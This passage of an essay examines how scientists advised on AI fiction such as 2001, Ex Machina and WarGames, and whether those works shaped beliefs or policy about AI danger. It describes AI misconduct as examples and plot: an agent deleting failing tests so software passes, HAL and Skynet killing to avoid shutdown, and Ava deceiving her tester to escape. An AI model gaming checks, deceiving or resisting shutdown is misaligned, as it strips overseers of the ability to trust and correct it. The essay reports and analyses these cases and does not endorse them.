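# How AI Fiction Made with Expert Advice Has Affected Beliefs about AI Danger

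## What expert-advised AI fiction is and how it could change beliefs

Scientists helped to make several of the best-known stories about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). Stanley Kubrick took advice from AI researchers on HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills most of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, helped to create *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film about swarms of killer drones. In 2025 a former OpenAI researcher and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a written scenario in which AI systems learn to deceive the company that built them. Viewers and politicians have mentioned such works when talking about AI. It is less clear whether the scientists' help gave anyone a more accurate picture of the danger, since a film made with excellent advice can still contain errors, and audiences can remember an accurate film for its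 least accurate scene.

### The danger in the stories

In most of these stories, the threat comes from misaligned AI, which pursues goals or acts in ways that its makers and users did not intend. For example, a programmer might ask an AI agent to make a piece of software pass all its tests, and the agent might delete the tests that fail. This satisfies the wording of the request but leaves the software broken. The agent doesn't need malice or consciousness to do this. The same kind of fault in a system that controls a spacecraft or a power grid could kill people.

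Misuse is a different problem, in which the system does what its user wants but the user wants something terrible. For example, an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person deciding each attack, may work exactly as intended for the terrorist who launches it. *Slaughterbots* is mostly about misuse, so a viewer can come away very worried about AI without having learned anything about misalignment.

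### How much the experts contributed

Expert-advised fiction is a film, programme or written story whose makers consulted scientists or engineers, or were scientists or engineers themselves. The experts' contributions vary widely. Some read a script and say which parts could not happen, others help to design the machine, including how it speaks and what it can do, and a few write the story. Works with no known expert input, such as *The Terminator*, may still have had uncredited advisers. David Kirby, who studies science and film at California Polytechnic State University, has done the most to document these advisers. In *Science Consultants, Fictional Films, and Scientific Practice*, Kirby (2003) identified 101 films from 1914 to 2001 whose makers had used science consultants. He thought the list was probably incomplete, and he had to search newspapers and magazines to find uncredited advisers.

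| Work | Year | Experts | Type of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 1968 | Marvin Minsky (AI), I. J. Good (statistics and computing), Frederick Ordway (spaceflight) and others | Help with the design of the machine |
| *WarGames* | 1983 | Willis Ware (computer security), Peter Schwartz (forecasting) | Check on plausibility |
| *The Terminator* | 1984 | None known | None known |
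| *Ex Machina* | 2014 | Murray Shanahan (AI), Adam Rutherford (genetics) | Check on plausibility |
| *Slaughterbots* | 2017 | Stuart Russell (AI), with the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation | Authorship, shared with a production company |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* | 2023 | None known | None known |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo (AI forecasting) and four co-authors | Authorship |

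The last column is rough, because one adviser can do several jobs. The overview *Scientists and scientific organizations can become involved in media production* lists the jobs Kirby found in interviews for a 2011 book: checking facts, shaping how things look, coaching actors, making the plot more plausible, suggesting dramatic situations and placing the science in its cultural setting. Film-makers no longer need personal contacts to find advisers, because the Science and Entertainment Exchange, a programme of the US National Academy of Sciences, keeps a database of experts. In JED's *How Hollywood Transforms Complex Science into Public Understanding* (2025), Kirby urged scientists to work through the Exchange and to offer a better idea with any objection.

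### What consultants do for a film

According to Kirby's *Scientists on the Set* (2003), film-makers consult scientists for realism and legitimacy. Scientists can help make a spectacle look possible, which keeps audiences interested. A studio can also have its scientist speak to the press, which lets it present the film's version of events as supported by science.

Film-makers decide which advice to follow. Kirby recounts a planning meeting for *Outbreak* (1995), a thriller about an Ebola-like epidemic, at which an executive producer asked for an evil, writhing virus. The consultant, Donna Cline, explained that viruses cannot move, and the film-makers accepted this. At the same meeting the director asked whether the second stage of the disease, including its skin lesions, could look "even kind of beautiful" on the lead actress, and Cline gave way. On *Contact* (1997), an adviser from the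 Jet Propulsion Laboratory said that an alien radio signal should sound like a nearly pure tone. The sound designers thought this dull and chose a noise that the adviser compared to a giant eating corn flakes. An adviser's name in the credits therefore reveals little about which parts of a film came from expert advice.

Viewers are in an even worse position, because film makes sound and unsound science look equally real, an effect Kirby calls naturalizing. A viewer of *2001* sees carefully engineered spacecraft and a lip-reading computer in the same sharp detail, and cannot tell from the screen which of them an engineer in 1968 would have vouched for. Publicity about the scientists who advised on the film makes this worse by lending their authority to everything in it. Kirby also argues that scientists worry too much about accuracy, because public attitudes to science follow a film's tone,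 such as whether its scientists are mad or its laboratory is secretive. That may well be true of attitudes, but the argument applies less well to beliefs about how an AI system goes wrong, because most of what a viewer could learn about that is in the details.

Expert advice can also mislead when the experts disagree. The only science consultant for *The Boys from Brazil* (1978), a film about clones of Hitler, was Derek Bromhall, an Oxford biologist. Biologists still disagreed about how to clone a mammal, including which cells to use, how to move the nucleus, and which animal to start with. The film shows Bromhall's method as the only one, and Kirby considers this typical because a film has room for only one version of nature. AI researchers disagree at least as much about how likely dangerous misalignment is and what it would look like. A film with a single AI adviser will tend to present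 that adviser's answer as settled fact.

Kirby's best-known idea is the diegetic prototype, a technology that film-makers and scientists want people to accept and that is shown working inside a story ("diegesis" is the film scholar's word for the story's world). Seeing it work makes it look possible and normal to viewers. *The Future Is Now* (Kirby, 2010) opens with the film *Threshold* (1981), in which a young woman receives a permanent artificial heart and walks out of hospital. The film's consultants included eleven medical doctors, one of whom, Robert Jarvik, modelled its heart on a real design, the Jarvik-7. Surgeons put a Jarvik-7 into a living patient the following year. The plot shows why people need the device, the operation shows that it works, and the patient's recovery shows that it does no harm. Kirby calls these effects need, viability and benevolence.

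Dangerous AI only partly fits Kirby's idea of the diegetic prototype. HAL is not benevolent, but it convincingly demonstrates that a computer could hold a conversation. A film can also promote a technology while making it frightening. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) is a horror story in which a man uses virtual reality to try to take over the world's computers. It angered many champions of virtual reality, yet Kirby found that it led directly to funding for real development. Kirby has also studied disaster films, where consultants help audiences "virtually witness" a catastrophe in the hope that people will act to prevent the real one. *Slaughterbots* was made with a similar aim. Kirby chose the cases that best showed the process at work, so they cannot show how often a film has no such effect. Kirby also ties the diegetic prototype's power to seeing the technology work, which readers of a written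 scenario such as *AI 2027* cannot do.

### How stories could shift what people believe

Kirby mostly studied how films get made, but media researchers have theories of how they affect audiences. The oldest that bears on AI fiction is cultivation, the theory that long exposure to the recurring pictures in entertainment slowly shifts what people believe about the real world. George Gerbner, of the University of Pennsylvania, began the underlying research in 1967, and he and four colleagues restated the theory in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). Researchers record what television shows, then ask heavy and light viewers of similar age, education and income about the world. On American television, half or more of the characters took part in violence in any given week, while under 1 percent of the population were victims of violent crime in a year, according to crime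 statistics. Heavy viewers gave answers closer to television's figures. They were also more inclined to think that most people cannot be trusted, which Gerbner's group named the "mean world" syndrome. The equivalent for AI would be that people who have watched decades of films in which computers turn on their owners think such a revolt more likely than similar people who have seen few of them.

The effects are small. Gerbner's group found a typical correlation of about .10 between viewing and belief, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A later meta-analysis of 3,842 effect sizes from 406 samples found .107, with little change over the decades. If half the public holds a belief, and the public is split evenly into heavy and light viewers, a correlation of .10 means that about 55 percent of heavy viewers hold the belief, compared with 45 percent of light viewers. Gerbner's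 group replied to critics that a shift of a few points across a whole population can decide an election. That is fair, but only a large survey can detect cultivation effects this small.

Gerbner thought that total viewing mattered and that single types of programme did not matter much, because people who watch more of one kind usually watch more of everything. Others disagree, and their version of the theory, genre-specific cultivation, looks at one kind of content, here science fiction. Bilandzic and Busselle (2012), in *A Narrative Perspective on Genre-Specific Cultivation*, point out that some subjects are concentrated in particular genres, as murder is in crime drama, and that audiences with hundreds of channels choose what they watch. The large meta-analysis found a stronger effect for overall viewing than for genre viewing, though the effect for overall viewing weakened over time. For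 social media, however, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, found an average effect of .123, with larger effects in studies of specific types of content.

The genre version seems to fit AI better, since rebellious computers are rare outside science fiction. But a survey question about how often someone watches science fiction doesn't separate *Ex Machina* from *The Terminator*, or either film from *Star Trek*, whose android Data is a hero. A correlation with science fiction viewing therefore cannot show what the experts' advice added.

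Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, and it can happen in one evening, whereas cultivation works over years. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative transportation*, describe it as a state in which all mental processes concentrate on the events of the narrative. Researchers think this absorption lowers resistance to what the story implies. Bilandzic and Busselle argue that it does so because following the characters, places and order of events takes effort, which leaves little capacity for objections. A viewer absorbed in *Ex Machina* wonders whether the robot Ava is sincere and does not ask whether one programmer in a remote house could have built her. Familiarity with the genre also helps, because regular viewers of science fiction take the robot for granted, while newcomers may keep noticing how unlikely it is.

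A story can also give people a frame, a central idea of what an issue is about. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) focuses on two competing frames for AI. The social progress frame presents a technology as a solution to problems. The Pandora's box frame presents it as running out of control, as with Skynet, the defence network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. People who see AI through the Pandora's box frame have a reason to be careful, but the frame alone gives them no idea what would go wrong first.

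Priming is the shortest-lived of these influences, so a shift measured five minutes after a film clip may be gone by the next morning. It means bringing something to mind just before a question, which may affect the answer. A pollster who mentions Skynet and then asks whether AI is dangerous may get more yeses than one who does not, because people tend to answer from whatever comes to mind most easily, usually things they have met recently or often. Cultivation may work partly in the same way. The psychologist L. J. Shrum found that heavy television viewers answer the relevant questions faster, which suggests that television strengthens existing attitudes more than it creates new ones.

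### Three links from adviser to policy

Three things have to happen for a scientist's advice on a film to change what a government does about AI, and showing that each happened takes a different kind of evidence.

The advice has to reach the script, and the best evidence that it did is documents from the time, such as letters, memos, and drafts from before and after the adviser's comments. Such records exist for some films. Kirby used archived memos to follow the novelist Robert Heinlein's arguments with the producers of *Destination Moon* (1950), including a long fight to keep dialogue about the military value of space travel. Interviews decades later are weaker evidence because advisers and directors both have reasons to remember the collaboration as close. Even with good records, it is hard to tell whether the writers would have come up with the same thing alone.

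The story also has to change its audience's beliefs. An ordinary survey can show that people who watch more science fiction hold different views of AI, but not which came first, since people with strong views about AI may seek out films about it. Bilandzic and Busselle concede that most cultivation research has this weakness and suspect that influence runs in both directions. A panel survey gives better evidence because it questions the same people at two or more times, so researchers can check whether earlier viewing predicts changes in their views. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who sees a clip, so they can tell whether it caused a change, but they usually test one short clip and measure responses immediately afterward. To isolate the experts' contribution, a study would also have to compare an expert-advised story with a similar one that had no advisers.

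Last, the audience has to affect policy, either as voters or as officeholders. Showing this requires documents or testimony that connect the film to the decision, dates that fit, and some reason to think that officials would otherwise have acted differently. Kirby said on the podcast *From the Crows' Nest* that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, both from 1998, affected US policy on asteroids and comets that pass near the Earth. They may have, but fragments of a comet had struck Jupiter in 1994, leaving scars visible through telescopes on Earth, and an official worried about impacts in 1998 could have had that in mind.

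### Sharpening and distorting

Even if all three links held for a film, people's beliefs about AI might be no more accurate than before. Judging this requires comparing the story with real systems, feature by feature. A story makes beliefs more accurate if it draws attention to features that real systems turn out to have, and less accurate if it draws attention to features they lack or hides features they have.

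One film can do both, as the *Outbreak* meeting shows. Cline kept out a writhing virus, which would have shown audiences a feature that viruses lack, but allowed flattering make-up that hid a real feature of the disease. An AI story in which a machine does harm by following its instructions to the letter draws attention to something that the test-deleting agent also did, while one in which a machine turns murderous on the day it becomes conscious points viewers to a warning sign that the agent never showed.

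A film may rightly leave its audience more worried about AI while teaching them to look for the wrong thing, so fear and accuracy have to be judged separately. Experts disagree too much for their views to be the standard of accuracy, so the comparison has to be with what AI systems have done. Any verdict is provisional because AI systems change. In 1990, when no computer could hold a conversation like HAL's, a critic could fairly have listed fluent speech among the features that real machines lacked.

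## Production records: what scientists contributed to HAL 9000 and Ex Machina

The makers of *2001* and *Ex Machina* and their scientific advisers have left letters, interviews and recorded memories that conflict on who had which idea. Most of these accounts date from years after they worked on the films.

### Kubrick's advisers

HAL runs the spaceship Discovery, which is carrying Dave Bowman, Frank Poole and three hibernating colleagues to Jupiter. It reports a fault in a part that keeps the ship in touch with Earth. Bowman and Poole test the part, find nothing wrong, and retreat into a sealed pod to discuss shutting HAL down, but it reads their lips through the window. HAL kills Poole on a space walk, switches off the hibernating crew's life support and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL piece by piece.

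Kubrick asked more than fifty organisations for technical advice on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Frederick Ordway, an engineer from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, worked on the film for two years. He and the designer Harry Lange insisted on knowing what every component of every spacecraft did, down to the labels on the buttons, even though script changes kept making their designs outdated. The film's reputation for accuracy rests on this work on the spacecraft, but HAL also came to seem credible because MGM claimed in its 1968 publicity that everything in the film could happen within thirty years, which included the computer.

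IBM's contribution is less clear. Its logo appears in the film, and The World's *American Icons* (2020) named an IBM research lab among the inspirations for HAL. In August 1966 Kubrick wrote to Roger Caras, an executive at his production company, to ask whether IBM knew that the story featured "a psychotic computer", because he did not want its staff to feel swindled. Caras replied that they knew and did not mind, as long as nobody linked IBM's name to the failure. Kubrick's question suggests that the breakdown was probably not IBM's idea.

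Garfinkel (1997) explained in *2001 Double Take* that the name HAL stood for "heuristic" and "algorithmic". AI researchers of the 1960s saw these as competing ways to make a machine think, the first by rules of thumb and the second by procedures that lead directly to a solution. Each letter of HAL comes one place before the matching letter of IBM in the alphabet, but Arthur C. Clarke, the novelist who wrote the film with Kubrick, insisted that this was a coincidence. The film did draw on a laboratory demonstration. Clarke had heard a computer at Bell Labs sing "Daisy Bell" in the early 1960s, and HAL sings the same song while Bowman disconnects it.

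The adviser on AI was Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the field's founders. In the 2011 Web of Stories recording *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky remembered that Kubrick visited him to ask about computer graphics, on a tour that included laboratories in California and Utah. Kubrick concluded that animators could do better, and artists drew HAL's flickering displays by hand. He then invited Minsky to the studio, where the two talked about AI at length. Minsky said that Kubrick "didn't tell me anything about the story exactly" because he only wanted to get the background right.

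Minsky gave the example of a question about whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. He remembered telling Kubrick that their voices would be very good by then but that he doubted they would understand much of what they were saying. HAL does have a beautiful voice, which the actor Douglas Rain recorded in a day and a half, but it also understands every word the astronauts say. The film therefore departs from the advice Minsky remembered giving on the ability that matters most to the plot.

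In *I created part of 2001*, Minsky (2011) also claimed to have designed the mechanical hands of the ship's pods. Kubrick told him a little about one part of the film, and Minsky sketched the hands on the back of an envelope. "They're exactly the ones he built", he said. His whole visit lasted about three days. In the film, HAL sends a pod after Poole, and Garfinkel assumed that it used the pod's arm to cut his air hose. Minsky's most definite contribution to *2001* may therefore be the device HAL used to kill Poole, though he didn't mention whether he knew what it was for.

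Kubrick also overruled Clarke, who had a degree in physics and mathematics and a background in aerospace. Clarke wanted to cut the lip-reading scene because he thought the image of a speaker's face held too little information for a computer ever to read lips. Kubrick kept it for its dramatic effect. HAL learns of the astronauts' plan to disconnect it only by reading their lips, so the killings depend on a capability that one of the film's two writers considered impossible.

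### The dispute over credit for HAL

Later writers, including some at the men's own universities, have credited HAL to either Minsky or I. J. Good. MIT News' *Scientists, fans mark HAL's birthday* described Minsky as "the scientific expert on the set". History Hit's *The Legacy of Hal 9000* went further and credited him with HAL's design and behaviour. Good was a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War and taught at Virginia Tech from 1967. A Virginia Tech library post suggested that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good". Another Virginia Tech page mentioned his work on the film alongside his earlier articles on "ultraintelligent machines", which it described as warnings.

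By his own account, Minsky heard almost nothing of the story, so the claim that he devised HAL's behaviour cannot be right unless Kubrick drew it from their general talk about AI without saying so. When Minsky discussed the film in Madrid in 2014, he praised Kubrick's "very sensitive treatment of speculations about the future" and did not present it as his own. The BBVA Foundation, which recorded the conversation, wrote in *'2001' and artificial intelligence* (2018) only that he had advised on "some aspects" of the film.

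Good's claim is hard to verify because nobody seems to have recorded what he told Kubrick, and accounts disagree about when they met. According to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), Good went briefly to Hollywood in 1967 to advise on scientific issues. The library post places the work before his move to the United States that same year. The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, gives no date. An earlier meeting in England, where Good lived and Kubrick was filming, is more plausible. Shooting began in December 1965, so advice given in 1967 probably came after the HAL scenes were finished.

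Minsky had a documented conversation but very little influence on the plot. Good's writings come much closer to the plot, but there is no record of a conversation with him, and the evidence supports nothing stronger than the library writer's "presumably." Whether Good deserves more credit depends on how closely HAL resembles what he had written.

### Good's argument about machines that design machines

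Kubrick consulted Good because of his publications on machine intelligence. The most famous, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), contains an argument that people still cite in debates about AI. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

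The argument's weak point is the step from one generation of machines to the next. A machine that is better than people at designing machines might still find each further improvement harder than the last, so progress would slow down instead of exploding. Good called the explosion unquestionable but did not prove it. He did answer an objection from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person when having children is easier. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably reach ultraintelligence by spending twice as much.

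In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wondered whether a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Good was writing six years before HAL objected to being disconnected, but the worst he imagined his machine doing was declining the work. He also thought that the world should eventually have only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

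In 1965, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, noticed that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. He read it as an admission that people would not know how to control the machine and would have to ask it. But a dangerous machine would have every reason to give a bad answer, and one willing to explain how to control it would already be fairly safe. Good had come nearer to a remedy in a 1959 report for IBM, where he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

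Good's 1965 paper was more optimistic than cautionary. He began it by declaring that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, by which he meant that humanity needed help with its problems. He changed his mind late in life, long after Kubrick consulted him in the 1960s. In biographical notes that he wrote for an award in 1998 and never read aloud, which Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

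HAL matches only part of this. It designs no successor and sets off no intelligence explosion, and it is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, since a single astronaut with a screwdriver defeats it. The film does show a failure of docility. An endnote to the 1962 essay comes closer to HAL's trouble. Good suggested there that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might have unsolvable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", in the way that companies and countries can grow too large. He immediately added that other explanations for the link between genius and madness were more acceptable. Still, a scientist had suggested in print before the film that a very large artificial brain could go mad.

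### Where HAL's breakdown came from

Kubrick and Clarke changed HAL a great deal as they wrote. Clarke's published notes on the drafts describe a walking robot called Socrates and then a ship's computer called Athena. The reason for the killings varied between versions and interviews, and continued to vary after the film came out. USC's *2001* describes how the 1984 sequel, *2010: The Year We Make Contact*, explained the killings.

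| Version | Why HAL kills |
|---|---|
| Draft screenplay, mid-1960s | Instructions to lie clash with HAL's programming to tell the truth, and it then fears disconnection |
| Film, 1968 | No reason given |
| Clarke's novel, 1968 | Orders to conceal the mission's purpose clash with its duty to report truthfully, and it then fears disconnection |
| Kubrick, in an interview published in 1970 | HAL cannot accept evidence that it has made a mistake |
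| *2010*, 1984 | Contradictory orders from the White House make HAL "paranoid" |

Clarke worked out the mechanism of HAL's breakdown in the most detail. In the novel, HAL knows that Discovery is going to investigate signs of an alien intelligence, and its superiors have ordered it to hide this from Bowman and Poole. HAL is bad at deceit, and the strain makes it start to commit errors involving the antenna link with Earth, which mission control uses to monitor its performance. When the astronauts decide to disconnect it, HAL takes this for death, because it has never been unconscious and does not know that it could wake up again. It also has orders to complete the mission alone in an emergency, and killing the crew would remove both the need to deceive them and the threat of disconnection.

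Clarke's HAL is a clear case of misaligned AI without malice. The people who gave HAL its orders created a conflict without noticing, and HAL resolved it in a way they never intended. The film gives viewers some of the same facts. After Bowman disconnects HAL, an official reveals in a recorded briefing that only HAL knew the true purpose of the voyage. But nobody connects the secret with the killings, as mission control does for Bowman in the draft. Without that scene, two well-informed viewers can leave the film with different explanations. Garfinkel described HAL as protecting the mission from people who were putting it at risk, while the engineer Andrew Boyd, in *Hal, the Computer*, described HAL as letting inner conflicts drive it to murder.

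Kubrick himself gave yet another explanation, telling the critic Joseph Gelmis that HAL had an emotional crisis because it could not face its own fallibility. On this account, HAL's personality caused the crisis, and better instructions from mission control would not have helped. He said computer theorists believed that a machine more intelligent than a person and able to learn from experience would inevitably develop emotions such as fear, love, hate and envy, and could therefore have a nervous breakdown.

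This remark is the best evidence that the idea of HAL's madness came from the experts. Kubrick didn't name the theorists, but he had talked to Minsky and Good, and Good had written that machines might feel pleasure and pain and that a large artificial brain might become unbalanced. Kubrick may well have heard this from Good in person or read it in his work. He could also have been looking for respectable support for a scene he already wanted.

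The writers most likely invented HAL's breakdown themselves, perhaps with some encouragement from what Kubrick had heard about emotional machines. Computers had caused deaths in films before 1968, and science fiction writers had already made machines break down over conflicting demands. In Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941), a robot that must not hurt people goes insane when it finds that both telling the truth and keeping silent will hurt them. Clarke knew Asimov's work well. Neither Minsky nor Good ever claimed to have suggested the conflict over secrecy, and in his letter about IBM, Kubrick worried that a company which had helped him would object to the plot.

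The wider idea that machines might escape control can't be credited solely to scientists or to fiction writers. Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. That was 17 years before HAL, but Turing cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which people destroy their machines for fear of being overtaken. In sentences that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, Good followed his remark about docility by calling it curious that the point came up so seldom outside science fiction, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Good had drawn on science fiction before he advised Kubrick, so even a letter from him to Kubrick describing a rebellious computer would not show that the idea began with scientists.

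### The advisers on *Ex Machina*

Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* had fewer experts, and they have described their work on it in detail. In the film, Caleb, a programmer, wins a week at the remote home of Nathan, the founder of the search company where he works. Nathan asks him to decide whether Ava, a robot with a woman's face and a visibly mechanical body, is conscious. Ava persuades Caleb that Nathan will destroy her, and Caleb reprograms the locks to let her out. Ava and another robot kill Nathan. Ava then leaves, with Caleb trapped in the house.

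Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, influenced *Ex Machina* before he met anyone involved in it. A friend of Alex Garland's believed, like the physicist Roger Penrose, that something not yet understood about consciousness makes a sentient machine impossible. Garland explained in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* that he instinctively disliked this view, and he started reading about AI to keep up with his friend. He came across Shanahan's book *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010), which proposes explaining consciousness in physical terms until the explanation reaches a metaphysical limit, if it ever does. The idea for the film came to Garland while he was working through this and similar arguments.

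Garland has told the story in other ways. He told City Newspaper that the plot came to him in Africa, where he was reading a book on the subject while preparing for the film *Dredd*. He told Awards Daily that he hadn't exactly done any research, and that the story "floated out" of reading he was doing for his own reasons. These versions are compatible, but he also told Scientific American that he had been working on the film for about 15 years, which would mean he began a decade before Shanahan's book. The book seems to have sharpened an interest he already had.

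Shanahan read the script when it was about 95 percent finished. In Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), he recalled correcting a few phrases, "tiny, tiny things", and was not sure he had ever officially been the scientific adviser. Around the film's release, he had told Colin Smith of Imperial College that his main influence came through his book and that he had little effect afterwards (*Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*).

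Shanahan can prove one contribution. Garland expected viewers to freeze the frame in which Caleb types code to open the locks, so he gave Shanahan one of the windows on Caleb's screen to fill. Shanahan wrote a short Python program that calculates prime numbers and uses them to decode a hidden message, the ISBN of his book. Viewers found it within a day of the film's appearance on a file-sharing network and criticised his coding style. The code is on screen while Caleb is arranging Ava's escape, but it has no bearing on how she escapes.

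Adam Rutherford, a geneticist and broadcaster, checked the dialogue. In Science Focus's piece on *Annihilation*, he recalled that Garland called the job a "sanity check", meant to avoid lines like "the neutrinos are mutating", which a scientist says in the disaster film *2012*. Rutherford often told Garland that a detail didn't matter, but Garland cared about it more than he did because he regretted never having had the science of an earlier film, *Sunshine*, properly checked.

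Both advisers then helped to promote the film. Shanahan took part in screenings with panel discussions and gave many interviews. Rutherford told The Sunday Post that the film's scientific and philosophical ideas were as robust as any he had seen in a film, and that he wasn't just saying so because he had worked on it. He may well have been right about the dialogue he had checked, but neither adviser had shaped the plot.

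### Testing Ava for consciousness

The clearest case of an expert changing the script of Ex Machina concerns the Turing test. In Turing's version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Garland showed the script to several people who could challenge it, and one objected that the test only works if the judge can't see the machine, whereas Caleb sits opposite Ava and can see into her torso. Garland then had the characters admit that this is not a Turing test. Nathan says the real challenge is to show Caleb that Ava is a robot and see whether he still feels that she is conscious.

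Garland did not name the challenger when he told Scientific American about this, but Shanahan's account suggests that Shanahan was not the challenger. He remembered admiring the line about the test when he read the script. He thought it made an important philosophical point and named the procedure "the Garland test". He also said that he had no input on the stages of Caleb's interviews. Either he saw a draft that Garland had already corrected on someone else's advice, or one of the two men misremembered. The exchange may have come from an unidentified adviser, though philosophers might most readily credit it to Shanahan, the film's AI expert.

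Shanahan's book more plausibly influenced the way Caleb changes his mind. It draws heavily on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked how people use words such as "consciousness" in ordinary life. People respond to a friend's behaviour by treating the friend as a fellow creature, without first inferring that the friend is conscious. Caleb likewise comes to treat Ava as a person after a few days of conversation, without ever assembling a proof. Shanahan said that he would "like to think" this came from his book "to an extent", and told the interviewer to ask Garland.

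The experts who advised on *Ex Machina* contributed mostly ideas about consciousness, which an AI does not need in order to be misaligned. The script touches on misalignment when Ava deceives Caleb, but no adviser has claimed to have contributed to that.

### Ava's escape

Shanahan stressed that the plot was Garland's and was in place before he arrived. Near the end of the film, Nathan reveals that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape, which would take imagination, manipulation and an understanding of other people. She does, and then goes further than Nathan had planned for. This resembles a badly designed safety test, and a viewer could learn from it about the risk of testing a deceptive machine with a gullible person.

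Garland told Awards Daily that Ava is the hero, a prisoner who tries to escape and has no good reason to trust either man. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, a group of leading AI scientists signed a letter about making sure AI systems do what people want. Garland told Scientific American that he agreed only as long as the systems were not self-aware. He thought sentient machines would have rights, and he objected to controlling them at all. Most researchers who worry about misalignment would say that a sentient machine could have rights and still be dangerous to the people around it.

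Garland's advisers were not trying to raise an alarm either. In The Independent's *Alex Garland's 'Ex Machina'*, Rutherford rejected Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race: "I don't think he knows what he's talking about". Shanahan was more cautious and wanted a public debate, since companies and governments might own such machines without any regulation, but he said he was excited overall. He told The Sunday Post that human-level AI had a good chance of arriving within a hundred years, and that researchers and companies would determine whether it was friendly or hostile. Shanahan, the only AI specialist on the film, therefore took the question of control seriously but thought it was a long way off, and nothing suggests that he pressed Garland to put it in the script.

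The only scene Shanahan is recorded as objecting to is the one in which Ava, after her escape, looks back over the house and smiles with nobody there to see it. He told Garland to cut the smile because it was "too human", but Garland kept it. Shanahan believed that Garland saw the smile as evidence of a mind like ours, since a machine with no inner life would have no reason to smile in private. Shanahan himself told Y Combinator that a very capable AI need not be human-like at all.

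The script originally ended with a scene much closer to that view. As Ava talks to the helicopter pilot who will fly her away, the audience perceives him as she does, through pulses and facial recognition data, with no ordinary sound. Garland filmed the scene and then cut it. In Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending* (2020), he called it "overly leading" and said that the special effects hadn't looked right. He said people already assumed that Ava was "just a cold bad robot doing cold bad things", and he didn't want to encourage them. Her voice was also meant to win sympathy. In WYPR's *More Fear of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence in Ex Machina* (2015), Garland said that the sound design gave her a "slightly nursery" quality to suggest innocence.

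These choices make sense in a story about a prisoner. They also leave viewers with two simple readings of Ava, as a wronged woman or a wicked robot, and crowd out a third, in which she is a machine that imitates human warmth because it sways Caleb, though she works nothing like him internally. Shanahan liked the uncertainty between these readings. Garland's complaint about "cold bad robot" interpretations suggests that many viewers settled on a reading he had not hoped for.

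### *The Terminator* without advisers

No scientific adviser on *The Terminator* has come to light. James Cameron, who directed it and wrote it with the producer Gale Anne Hurd, traced it to a nightmare he had while ill in Rome, in which a metal skeleton dragged itself out of an explosion. The other known source is fiction. After Harlan Ellison complained that the film resembled his work, including an episode of *The Outer Limits* about a soldier from the future, the companies behind the film settled and added an acknowledgement to the credits. Cameron had studied some physics at college, but he wasn't trying to predict how computers would develop.

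Cameron explains the machines' revolt in a few lines of dialogue. A soldier from the future says that the military trusted Skynet to run everything, and that it became intelligent, decided that all people were a threat and started a nuclear war. The sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), adds that Skynet attacked when its operators panicked and tried to switch it off. That is close to HAL's motive in Clarke's novel, although the series had no known adviser. A screenwriter evidently doesn't need a scientist to think of a computer that kills to avoid being shut down. But Cameron didn't have to invent the idea from nothing, because he had seen *2001* as a teenager and has often said that it made him want to direct films.

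## A case report: WarGames and Reagan's computer security directive

In both *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984), the American military gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles. The *WarGames* writers had far more expert help, and President Ronald Reagan saw the film the day after it opened. Fifteen months later he signed a directive on computer security, which several writers have since traced to that viewing. The case that a film changed government policy is stronger for *WarGames* than for any other film about dangerous computers.

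### How the story acquired its computers

Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes began WarGames with a story that had no computers in it. Lasker had seen a television programme about Stephen Hawking and imagined the physicist finding a unified theory of nature but being unable to tell anyone. He thought such a man would need a successor, and came up with a delinquent boy who was too clever for his surroundings. The physicist became Stephen Falken, the reclusive scientist who built the film's computer.

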